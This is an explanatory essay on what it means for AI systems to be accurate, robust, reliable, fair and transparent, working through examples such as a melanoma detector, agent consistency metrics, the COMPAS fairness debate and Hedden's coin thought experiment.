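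Sensitivity and specificity are success rates too, and they depend on which melanomas and which healthy moles people photograph, not just on the detector. Suppose the detector finds 95% of advanced melanomas and 75% of early ones. If three-quarters of the clinic's melanomas are advanced, its sensitivity there is 90%. If only a quarter of melanomas among the general public are advanced, its sensitivity falls to 80%, and the last column of the table is too optimistic.

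### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a system meets this requirement without making four choices, each partly technical and partly about values.

**Selecting metrics.** Overall accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, doesn't count missed melanomas, while recall, another name for sensitivity, doesn't count false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 92.5% for the detector in both places and only 50% for the "no melanoma" program. It corrects for the rarity of melanoma but doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

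A developer can weight each missed melanoma by a factor *U*, the number of false alarms that would be as bad. Among the general public, the detector's errors are then as bad as 4,995 + 10*U* false alarms, and those of the "no melanoma" program are as bad as 100*U*, so the detector does less harm only if *U* is above 55.5. In the clinic, the totals are 40 + 20*U* for the detector and 200*U* for the program, so the detector does less harm if *U* is above about 0.22. Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 30 false alarms should want the detector in the clinic but not for the general public. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor assumes that we can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some people reject that assumption.

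Developers often combine precision and recall into an F1-score, their harmonic mean. The detector scores about 0.86 in the clinic and 0.03 among the general public. A variant has a parameter, β, that gives either precision or recall more weight, but its effect isn't linear, so an auditor can't easily tell from the score which errors the developer cared about. A weighted sum is easier to interpret. Reporting precision and recall separately is clearer still, although the developer must then decide how high each has to be.

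The test cases should resemble the people who will use the system. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of groups such as women and men the same in the test data as in the full data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women, so a failure in that group may go unnoticed. Photographs from different cameras, or several photographs of the same patient, complicate sampling further.

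The result would also be uncertain, because a random sample of 10,000 people from the general public would include only about ten melanomas. If the detector found nine of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%.

**Setting thresholds.** The last choice is what score is good enough, which depends on the system's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a detector that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should perform better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could perform less well. Anyone making such a comparison must also decide, for example, whether to use the average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the system must do better on every metric. If the system does something that nobody did before, there is no human performance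 to compare it with, so somebody has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

Roughly, a system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

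They analyse robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

$$d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for every } m \in D_M$$

Here *D*<sub>M</sub> is the domain, *α*<sub>T</sub> is the tolerance, and *d*<sub>T</sub> measures the distance between the target's original state and its state when the modifier is set to *m*.

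For the melanoma detector, the target could be its sensitivity and the modifier could be how people take the photographs. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% with the hospital's camera. In daylight, it is 88% with one phone and 86% with another, but under yellow light it is 79% with either phone. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the detector is robust if the domain covers only the two phones in daylight, but not if it also includes yellow light. With a tolerance of twelve points, it is robust in both domains. These verdicts are compatible because each is relative to a particular domain and tolerance.

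The condition must hold for every case in the domain, so one bad case breaks robustness, however rare it is. A measure of average performance would give a rare case little weight. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat robustness as a guarantee about the worst case within stated limits. They think a domain covering every possible change generally makes little sense, because a model always does worse under some conditions.

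Robustness isn't always a merit. The sensitivity of the program that always answers "no melanoma" is perfectly robust, because it stays at zero whichever camera is used. Freiesleben and Grote therefore hold that analysing a model's robustness only makes sense once the model performs well under ordinary conditions. They also mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's output. Some of these maps proved robust to changes in the model itself, which makes them unreliable as explanations of that model.

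*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collects rival definitions of robustness and proposes asking two questions about each: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The table sorts the definitions by their answers.

| Source of the definition | Robustness of what? | Robustness to what? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ISO/IEC report on neural networks | level of performance | any circumstances |
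| A study of model parameters | performance | miscalculated parameters |
| Freiesleben and Grote, as Tamponi and colleagues summarise them | predictive performance | variations in input data |
| Computer vision, where several uses coexist | performance | unseen test images, new domains, manipulated or naturally degraded images, or deliberate attacks |
| A study of text classification | the prediction | replacing words, up to a calculated "safe radius" |
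| A study of changing conditions | ability to cope | unforeseen shifts in real-world data |

Taken literally, the first definition requires the universal domain that Freiesleben and Grote reject. Performance on unseen test images, by contrast, may just be ordinary accuracy, since it need not involve any change in conditions. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* similarly argues that researchers mostly measure robustness with task metrics such as accuracy and lack a theoretical justification for doing so. Tamponi and colleagues find that all the definitions share the idea of stable performance, but consider it too abstract to test.

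Which measure of performance should be reliable depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should keep precision high, even if it excludes some acceptable videos. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop owner may care more about recall and accept false alerts.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers, both using the same broad type of neural network, to show how much answers to the question "robust to what?" can differ. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups compared the same performance metric before and after the change. A hospital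 told only that the tuberculosis classifier was "robust" could easily assume that it would resist tampering, which the second study didn't test.

### The reliability of AI agents

The conditions under which a system is reliable are harder to state for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard engineering definitions of reliability, like the ISO/IEC one, are hard to apply to agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing.

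They don't offer a new definition of reliability. Instead they measure four components, using twelve metrics:

- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and failing tools;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

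One consistency metric shows why a success rate isn't enough. If an agent's success rate at task *t* is *p̂*<sub>t</sub> over repeated attempts, its score for that task is

$$1 - 4\,\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

and the metric is the average of these scores over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, so it scores 1. The other succeeds three times in five at every task, so it scores 0.04. A company can keep the first agent away from the four tasks it fails, but it has no such option with the second. (An agent that fails everything also scores 1, much like the "no melanoma" program.)

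Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, mainly in customer service. The models' confidence matched their success noticeably better, but their consistency improved little. Most models handled failing tools well, but many remained sensitive to how the instructions were worded.

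Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare disasters, and they acknowledge that such choices are subjective. They also accept that a component may be undesirable for some purposes. For example, someone using an agent to brainstorm doesn't want the same ideas every time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more components, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

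Splitting reliability into components doesn't remove the reference class problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an outcome consistency of 0.86 across four tasks combined, but only 0.73 on one of them. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents can be stable when they retry a task and still approach different tasks in very different ways.

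*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the most accurate of its five agents was also the most consistent. This is weak evidence against treating accuracy and reliability as separate, because the agents passed 93% of their runs on average, and by the formula above an agent with that pass rate must score at least about 0.74 for consistency, however its failures are spread. The same agents reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, so their own estimates were a poor guide to when they would succeed.

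### What remains open once everything is stated

Suppose the melanoma detector's vendor now states every parameter. The vendor claims that sensitivity stays within five percentage points of 90% when adults take photographs in daylight with either of two named phones. A buyer can check that claim, but may still ask why the tolerance is five points.

Among 100,000 members of the general public, 100 have melanoma, so each percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to one person. A tolerance of five points means accepting up to five more missed melanomas. An arbitrary line can settle whether the tolerance should be 5 or 5.1 points. The formula doesn't determine whether it should be 5 or 20, because that depends on how much harm to accept in return for letting people use their own phones.

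The right tolerance also depends on who checks the results. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores before testing begins. This stops a vendor from choosing them after seeing the results, but it leaves open how high they should be.

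The other gap concerns conditions that nobody foresaw. The vendor's claim covers only the stated domain, so it doesn't extend to a third phone. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a case belongs to the domain. Suppose one of the named phones receives an update that automatically smooths skin in photographs. The phone is still on the list, but the vendor tested it without the smoothing, and the words "photographs taken with this phone" don't settle whether the promise still holds. This is an example of what Waismann called open texture.

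Using a system can also change the conditions in which it works. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to help decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Some high-risk patients, or people who distrust algorithms, may start to avoid that hospital, and the model then makes predictions about a different population from the one its developers had in mind. The melanoma detector could have a similar effect if people it cleared at home stopped going to the clinic. The proportion of clinic patients with melanoma would change, and so would the share of alarms that are right, even though the software had not changed.

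## Why is there no single definition of fairness?

A buyer can check a claim about reliability once the vendor states the task and the conditions. But two buyers can agree on the task, the applicants and every figure in the test results and still disagree about whether the tool is fair, because they want different figures to be equal. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven criteria of this kind, and *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* (Fleisher) mentions a list of twenty-one. Three comparisons between groups and one between individuals cover most of the ideas behind these criteria.

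### Four criteria and the ideas behind them

Suppose the ranking tool now marks each application "pass" or "reject", and the recruiter interviews everyone who passes. Let *A* be the applicant's group, *m* for men and *w* for women. Let *Y* be 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let *Ŷ* be 1 if the tool passes the applicant and 0 if it rejects them.

The tool has **equal selection rates** if the same proportion of each group passes:

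$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w)$$

One fairness criterion rests on the moral idea that groups should share a benefit in proportion to how many of their members apply for it. Hedden notes that many researchers reject this criterion because even a tool that never made a mistake would violate it whenever a larger share of one group's applicants were qualified. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks the criterion suits employment and admissions, where the law may require it, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

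The tool has **equal error rates** if unqualified men and women are equally likely to pass, and qualified men and women are equally likely to be rejected:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=w) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Under this criterion, people with the same actual outcome should face the same risk of a mistake. Researchers also call it "equalised odds" or "separation".

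The tool has **equal predictive value** if a pass is equally likely to be right for both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=m) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=w)$$

The idea is that a verdict should be equally good evidence whoever receives it, so the recruiter has no reason to read a woman's pass differently from a man's. The counterpart for tools that give scores is calibration within groups. If 100 men and 100 women each score 0.7, about 70 in each group should be qualified.

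**Individual fairness** compares people one by one. Let *h(x)* be the probability that applicant *x* passes, and let *δ(x, x′)* measure, from 0 to 1, how much two applicants differ in the respects that matter. The tool is individually fair if

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le \delta(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair of applicants}$$

so two applicants who differ by 0.1 can differ in their chances by at most ten percentage points. This puts the old principle of treating like cases alike into symbols, but somebody still has to choose *δ*, just as somebody had to choose what counts as "qualification".

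The same principle doesn't determine which group criterion to use either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that it supports both equal error rates and equal predictive value. The "like cases" could be people with the same qualifications, who should get the same verdict, or people with the same verdict, who should be equally likely to be qualified.

### Why the criteria conflict

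These two readings conflicted in 2016 over COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending. ProPublica journalists looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, and found that Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a "high risk" label (Green, 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label indicated a similar probability of reoffending for both races. Both had their figures right, but ProPublica was asking for equal error rates and Northpointe for equal predictive value.

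The hiring tool shows why a better programmer couldn't have satisfied both. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified, perhaps because local employers have trained more men in sales. The tool treats men and women alike in two ways. It passes 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of those it passes in each group are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
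| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Predictive value | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

An unqualified man is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman. This gap follows from the other figures, even though nobody programmed it into the tool.

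Call the share of qualified people in a group its base rate, *p*. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of qualified people who pass, FPR, the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who pass, and PPV the predictive value of a pass. In any group, the qualified people who pass make up *p* × TPR of the group, and the unqualified people who pass make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. Among those who pass, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV) to PPV, so

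$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

which rearranges to the formula in Chouldechova's paper:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the women. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different *p*, their FPRs have to differ.

The vendor can equalize the false positive rates only by creating a different disparity between men and women. If the tool passes 12 more unqualified women, the women's false positive rate rises to 20%, but only 16 of the 32 women who pass are qualified. The recruiter then has a reason to trust a woman's pass less than a man's. If the vendor instead cuts the men's false positive rate to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 80%, the tool will find only 20% of the qualified men. Raising the women's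 selection rate to match the men's would reduce the share of passing women who are qualified even further, because to pass 50 women, the tool would have to include at least 30 who aren't qualified.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found that COMPAS had roughly equal predictive value for both groups at the usual cut-offs for "high risk", and that because the groups reoffended at different rates, its error rates had to differ too, whichever of those cut-offs Northpointe chose.

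The conflict has exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the formula can give both groups the same false positive rate. If the tool predicts perfectly, it makes no errors in either group. A pass-or-reject tool doesn't have to be perfect, as long as everyone it passes is qualified. For example, a tool that passed 25 of the qualified men, 10 of the qualified women and nobody else would have equal error rates and equal predictive value, though it would miss half of the qualified people in each group. Even a perfect tool wouldn't have equal selection rates here, because it would pass 50 men and 20 women.

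In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that give scores. They required calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both. A tool can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so the company can't avoid the problem by replacing the tool with a recruiter.

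### What the theorem leaves open

This result, often called "the impossibility of fairness", doesn't show that the word "fair" is hopelessly vague or contradicts itself. The conflicting criteria are exact, with no borderline cases, and they would still conflict if everyone used "fair" with perfect precision. "Fair" would be incoherent only if it required every criterion at once. Similarly, a flat usually can't be both the largest and the cheapest in town, but that doesn't make "a good flat" a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two critics who say that calling the clash an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

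The theorem doesn't determine which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, some researchers relax or reformulate the criteria until they are compatible, while others rank some above the rest. A more radical response is to deny that fairness requires most of these criteria.

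### Hedden's coins

Hedden defends that response with a thought experiment. Everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No algorithm could be expected to do better, and nobody's room makes any difference to their prediction. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

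| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

Selection rates, error rates and predictive value all differ between the rooms, although the base rates are the same. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. Of Hedden's eleven criteria, calibration within groups is the only one the algorithm can't violate. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since one fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness doesn't require it.

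His conclusion concerns only unfairness to individuals because of their group, and only in predictions, not in the decisions people base on them. He also allows that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for instance because it suggests that a tool is using a proxy for race.

One reply to the coin example comes from a paper that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues and summarises in *People are not coins* (2023). According to Fleisher, they argue that the labels give each coin's own chance, whereas a trained system infers what one person will do from what other people did, and the fairness criteria are meant for such inferences. Fleisher answers that it is easy to change the example to meet this objection. The coins could come from factory runs with a shared bias, and the labels could record how earlier coins from the same run behaved. The algorithm would then predict each coin's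 behaviour from that of other coins, and it would still seem fair.

I find harder to dismiss the point that rooms aren't social groups.

Being poor or Black can affect where someone lives, how often the police stop them and what an employer can find out about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that such people face "evidentiary unfairness". In this argument, a borrower from a poor neighbourhood who would certainly repay has trouble proving it, because most of the available evidence is about the neighbourhood. Unequal error rates can be a symptom of this problem, which couldn't arise in Hedden's example, where a person's room has no effect on their coin.

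Other critics attack calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. Calibration is appealing because calibrated scores supposedly "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that they don't, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that 100 women score 0.7 and 70 of them are qualified, the same proportion as among men with that score. Fifty of these women are returning from a career break, and 45 of those are qualified, against 25 of the other 50. A score of 0.7 then means a 90% chance of being qualified for the women returning from a break and a 50% chance for the others. This is the reference class problem again. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because with any other predictor we can define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong. A defender of calibration could require it only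 for groups such as sex and race, but would then have to explain why those groups determine what a score means for an individual.

Fleisher offers a counterexample to the claim that fairness requires calibration. A city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child and treatment is cheap, so the system gives every house the top score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a higher probability of lead in their houses. The scores therefore aren't calibrated, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could reply that his claim was about predictions, and that giving every house the top score is a decision to treat them all. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration necessarily means unfair bias.

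Calibration is not enough for fairness either, as Hedden accepts. Fleisher describes a bank that scores applicants only by postcode so that it can turn away Black borrowers. The bank's scores are still calibrated if people in the same postcode default at similar rates whatever their race.

Fleisher concludes that the criteria are evidence of fairness or unfairness, rather than definitions of fairness. For the hiring tool, a gap between 20% and 5% is a reason to look for its cause, which might be a faulty tool, unequal training or nothing objectionable. Fleisher's view also explains why forcing the figures to match can be useless. Northpointe could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising the scores of white defendants, but this wouldn't help any Black defendant.

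### Green's case for looking beyond the decision

Green thinks the whole debate has the wrong focus. He distinguishes formal equality, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that put people in unequal positions beforehand. A college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality. But if Black pupils went to worse-funded schools, the college also carries that disadvantage into its admissions decisions. All the statistical criteria above are formal because they take applicants' existing circumstances as given.

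Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people whom the decision goes against. In the hiring example, employers could train more women in selling. If 50 of the 100 women were qualified, the same tool would have a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes while keeping its 80% figures, and the conflict would be gone. The company could also offer rejected applicants a paid trial, so that a mistaken rejection would harm them less.

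Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The theorem stays true, but his first reform removes one of its conditions and his second makes the decision matter less. Hedden disagrees with Green about a good deal, but he also suggests that the best response to an unfair outcome may be to change something other than the algorithm. However, these reforms take time. A company that has to fill its sales jobs this month can't wait for the training schemes, so it still has to decide which figures should be equal for these applicants.

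### Which groups, which good, which baseline

Even after a company settles on one fairness criterion, it has to choose which groups to compare, and that choice can change whether the tool counts as fair. Suppose there are 20 qualified applicants in each of four groups, and the tool passes 10 of the younger men, 18 of the older men, 18 of the younger women and 10 of the older women. Audits by sex and by age would both show no gap, because the tool passes 28 of 40 men, women, younger people and older people alike. But a qualified older woman has a 50% chance of passing, while a qualified younger woman has a 90% chance.

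It can also be unclear what belonging to a group consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a tool that isn't given applicants' sex but favours people who studied mathematics. Some philosophers argue that because schools and families steer boys towards mathematics, studying it is part of what it means socially to be male, so the tool does take sex into account. Others think we can separate a person's sex from the traits that go with it. An auditor who compares men and women "with the same degree" assumes this second view, perhaps without knowing it.

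Whether a gap in false positive rates is unfair depends partly on whether a false positive helps or hurts the person who gets it. In hiring, it gives someone an interview they didn't qualify for, so a rejected unqualified woman has a rather weak complaint about the 5%. If the company used similar software to flag applicants for suspected fraud, a false positive would put an innocent person under suspicion, and a gap between 20% and 5% would look much worse. Fleisher retells a case in which a scoring system much like COMPAS decides which defendants get vouchers for free anger management counselling. More men than women get vouchers they don't need, which hardly seems unfair to anyone.

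The baseline is whatever we compare the result with. Suppose 100 men and 20 women apply for the sales jobs, and half of each group gets an interview. The selection rates are equal among applicants, but women got only 10 of the 60 interviews in a town where half the workforce is female. The shortage may have begun with the advertising. Researchers cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia found that an advertisement for science and engineering careers, meant to be neutral, reached more men than women, probably because other advertisers had paid more for women's attention. Whether the company should answer for such a gap depends on where we think its responsibility starts, and people in different countries may well disagree about that.

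### How two fields use the word

Researchers in different fields tend to define fairness differently. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 software reviews defined fairness as the absence of bias or discrimination in how a system distributes results. Nineteen also referred to how the system reaches its decisions, and nineteen treated fairness as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 human-science papers, 23 described fairness as a product of history, power and structural inequality, and seven argued that people should refuse to build some technologies, such as surveillance systems, because nothing could make them fair.

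The contrast is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Valença and de Souza Santos selected human-science papers that examined the social effects of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, so they were unlikely to find many whose authors considered a metric enough. For these papers, they also dropped their question about metrics because it didn't apply. An engineer and a sociologist who disagree about the hiring tool may therefore be answering different questions, one about how the tool treats this month's applicants and the other about how such tools affect the job market.

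### Models with no fixed use

Every criterion so far assumes that we know what the system is for. *Y*, for example, stood for being qualified to sell things. A general-purpose language model might be used both to rank applications and to write bedtime stories, so it has no single *Y*, no fixed population and no single benefit to share out. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that such a model can't be fair in the strict sense these frameworks define, even by a single nontrivial metric, and that better testing methods wouldn't change this.

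One obstacle to a single definition is that developers can't keep sensitive information out of a model's training data. A bank can delete the "sex" column from a spreadsheet, but ordinary text is full of clues such as names, pronouns and mentions of women's rowing teams. Fairness also has different requirements for different uses and populations. Giving men and women identical advice may be fair in careers guidance but unfair in medicine if their symptoms differ.

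The remaining obstacle to a single definition is that fairness doesn't compose, meaning that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. Suppose 40 qualified men and 40 qualified women apply to a company that uses two models and interviews only the people both approve. Each model approves 20 of the men and 20 of the women. If the models approve the same 20 men but agree on only 10 of the women, a qualified man has a 50% chance of an interview and a qualified woman has a 25% chance. The hiring process would fail an audit for equal treatment of qualified people, even though each model would pass it.

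These arguments count against certifying a model as fair in general. They are much weaker against testing one use of it, because the company can still specify the job, the applicants and the benefit, and then audit the whole process, including any other models involved.

The scheme from Truong and colleagues, with its benefits, arbitrary factors and decisive factors, is a way of doing this for generative AI. It builds on a principle that Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) set out in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. The principle is useful here because several of the rival criteria turn out to be the same formula with different entries:

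| Benefit | Morally decisive factor | Resulting criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a pass | none, everyone has an equal claim | equal selection rates |
| a pass | actual qualification | equal error rates |
| a correct verdict | the verdict received | equal predictive value |

Some philosophers, including Loi and Heitz (2022) in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, accept this variety and hold that different criteria are necessary for fairness in different contexts. Fleisher objects that one can keep the context fixed, change a few details of the case, and produce a fair system that violates the supposedly necessary criterion. If he is right, an assessor can use the table to decide which gap to look for, but not what to conclude from finding it.

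Truong and colleagues use their scheme to examine three published metrics for stereotyping in generated text, and find that none allows for any decisive factor. For example, one metric compares the emotional tone of stories about a cleaner and an office worker, and leaves no room for a justified difference.

A decisive factor can correlate with an arbitrary one, as unbroken employment can in hiring. A developer may think it fair to give paying subscribers better answers, since they paid for them. But poorer people are less likely to subscribe, and wealth may be an arbitrary factor when someone asks about a child's fever.

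## What must be visible, and to whom, for a system to be transparent?

People call at least five different things "transparency", and a vendor can offer some of them without the others. An auditor who suspects that a tool for ranking applicants is unfair needs information that the vendor may never have published. A rejected applicant needs different information and would probably find the auditor's of little use.

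| What people call transparency | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
| --- | --- |
| Notice that AI is in use | The company tells applicants that software ranks them |
| Explanation of one decision | An applicant learns why she came 74th |
| Interpretability | Somebody can follow how the tool turns an application into a rank |
| Access to the model | Outsiders can run the tool on test applications, or download it |
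| Disclosure about data and development | The vendor publishes what it trained the tool on and how it tested it |

The applicant first needs notice, because she can't question a ranking she doesn't know about. She then needs a reason she can dispute. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes falsifiable claims and somebody will change the decision if those claims prove false. If the applicant is told "You have four years of experience", she may be able to prove that she has ten, but "Other candidates were a closer match" gives her no specific claim to disprove.

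The recruiter needs to know when to overrule the hiring tool, for instance when an applicant is changing careers, because the tool often misjudges such people. The auditor needs results for many applicants, sorted by group, and ideally a way to submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The developer needs the code, the parameters and the training data to trace a fault to its cause.

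Meeting one person's needs can leave others uninformed. Suppose the vendor truthfully tells every rejected woman why the tool rejected her, and the reason is often "gap in employment". None of the women can see from this that the tool rejects women more often than men. If the vendor instead gives the auditor everything under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor can find the pattern, but the women still don't know why they were rejected. Publishing the code would meet the needs of developers elsewhere, but probably no one else's.

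### Understandable to whom, and for what?

The word "interpretability" itself has several meanings. Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretable models so they could trust them, look for causes, judge whether the models would work in new conditions, get useful information, or check that decisions were ethical. He thinks people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. For example, a hiring algorithm should choose productive people ethically and legally, but developers usually can't optimise directly for ethics and legality.

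These aims call for different kinds of understanding. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, patients with asthma would have received less of it. To spot that danger, someone has to see how asthma affects the model's predictions in general. A doctor who only wants help with one diagnosis may learn more from a few similar past cases, even though they reveal nothing about how the model works.

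Lipton distinguishes three meanings of "understanding how the model works." A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step makes sense separately. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove it will reach a unique solution. A simple type of model doesn't guarantee any of these. A huge decision tree can be harder to work through than a small neural network, and the weight a flu model gives to vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

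"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton points out that the limits of human thinking narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also observes that people have none of these three kinds of transparency. A recruiter can't describe what her brain did when she rejected a candidate. She can only give reasons afterwards. When a tool's developers give reasons this way, researchers call it a post-hoc explanation. A company that rejects the tool as a "black box" but accepts the recruiter's reasons is holding the tool to a stricter standard.

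Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people with a stake in it, so we first need an account of what it means to understand one. He would relax the requirement that explanations be true, because he thinks many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet, and he recommends simpler models that approximate the original. Similarly, an underground railway map distorts distances, which makes it easier for passengers to use but useless to anyone digging a tunnel.

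Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson defend a context-sensitive view of explanation in medical AI, which they call explanatory pragmatism. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) cites them in arguing that the content and form of a disclosure depend on its audience and context.

### Can't an explanation simply be true?

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false, which is the obvious objection to these pragmatic views. An applicant may accept that a tool marked her down for lack of experience when it actually did so for a career break. The opposing view holds that explanation has an objective core, faithfulness to what the model actually does, and that the audience affects only the wording and detail. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) places Lipton on the pragmatic side because he treats interpretability as serving human purposes. But Lipton also asks how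 anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing", which makes sense only if being correct is different from satisfying the audience.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often explain the same prediction differently. If faithfulness determined the explanation, good methods should largely agree. The study compared six methods that score how much each feature of an input mattered. Two, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input and observe how the output changes. The other four use gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to small changes in each feature.

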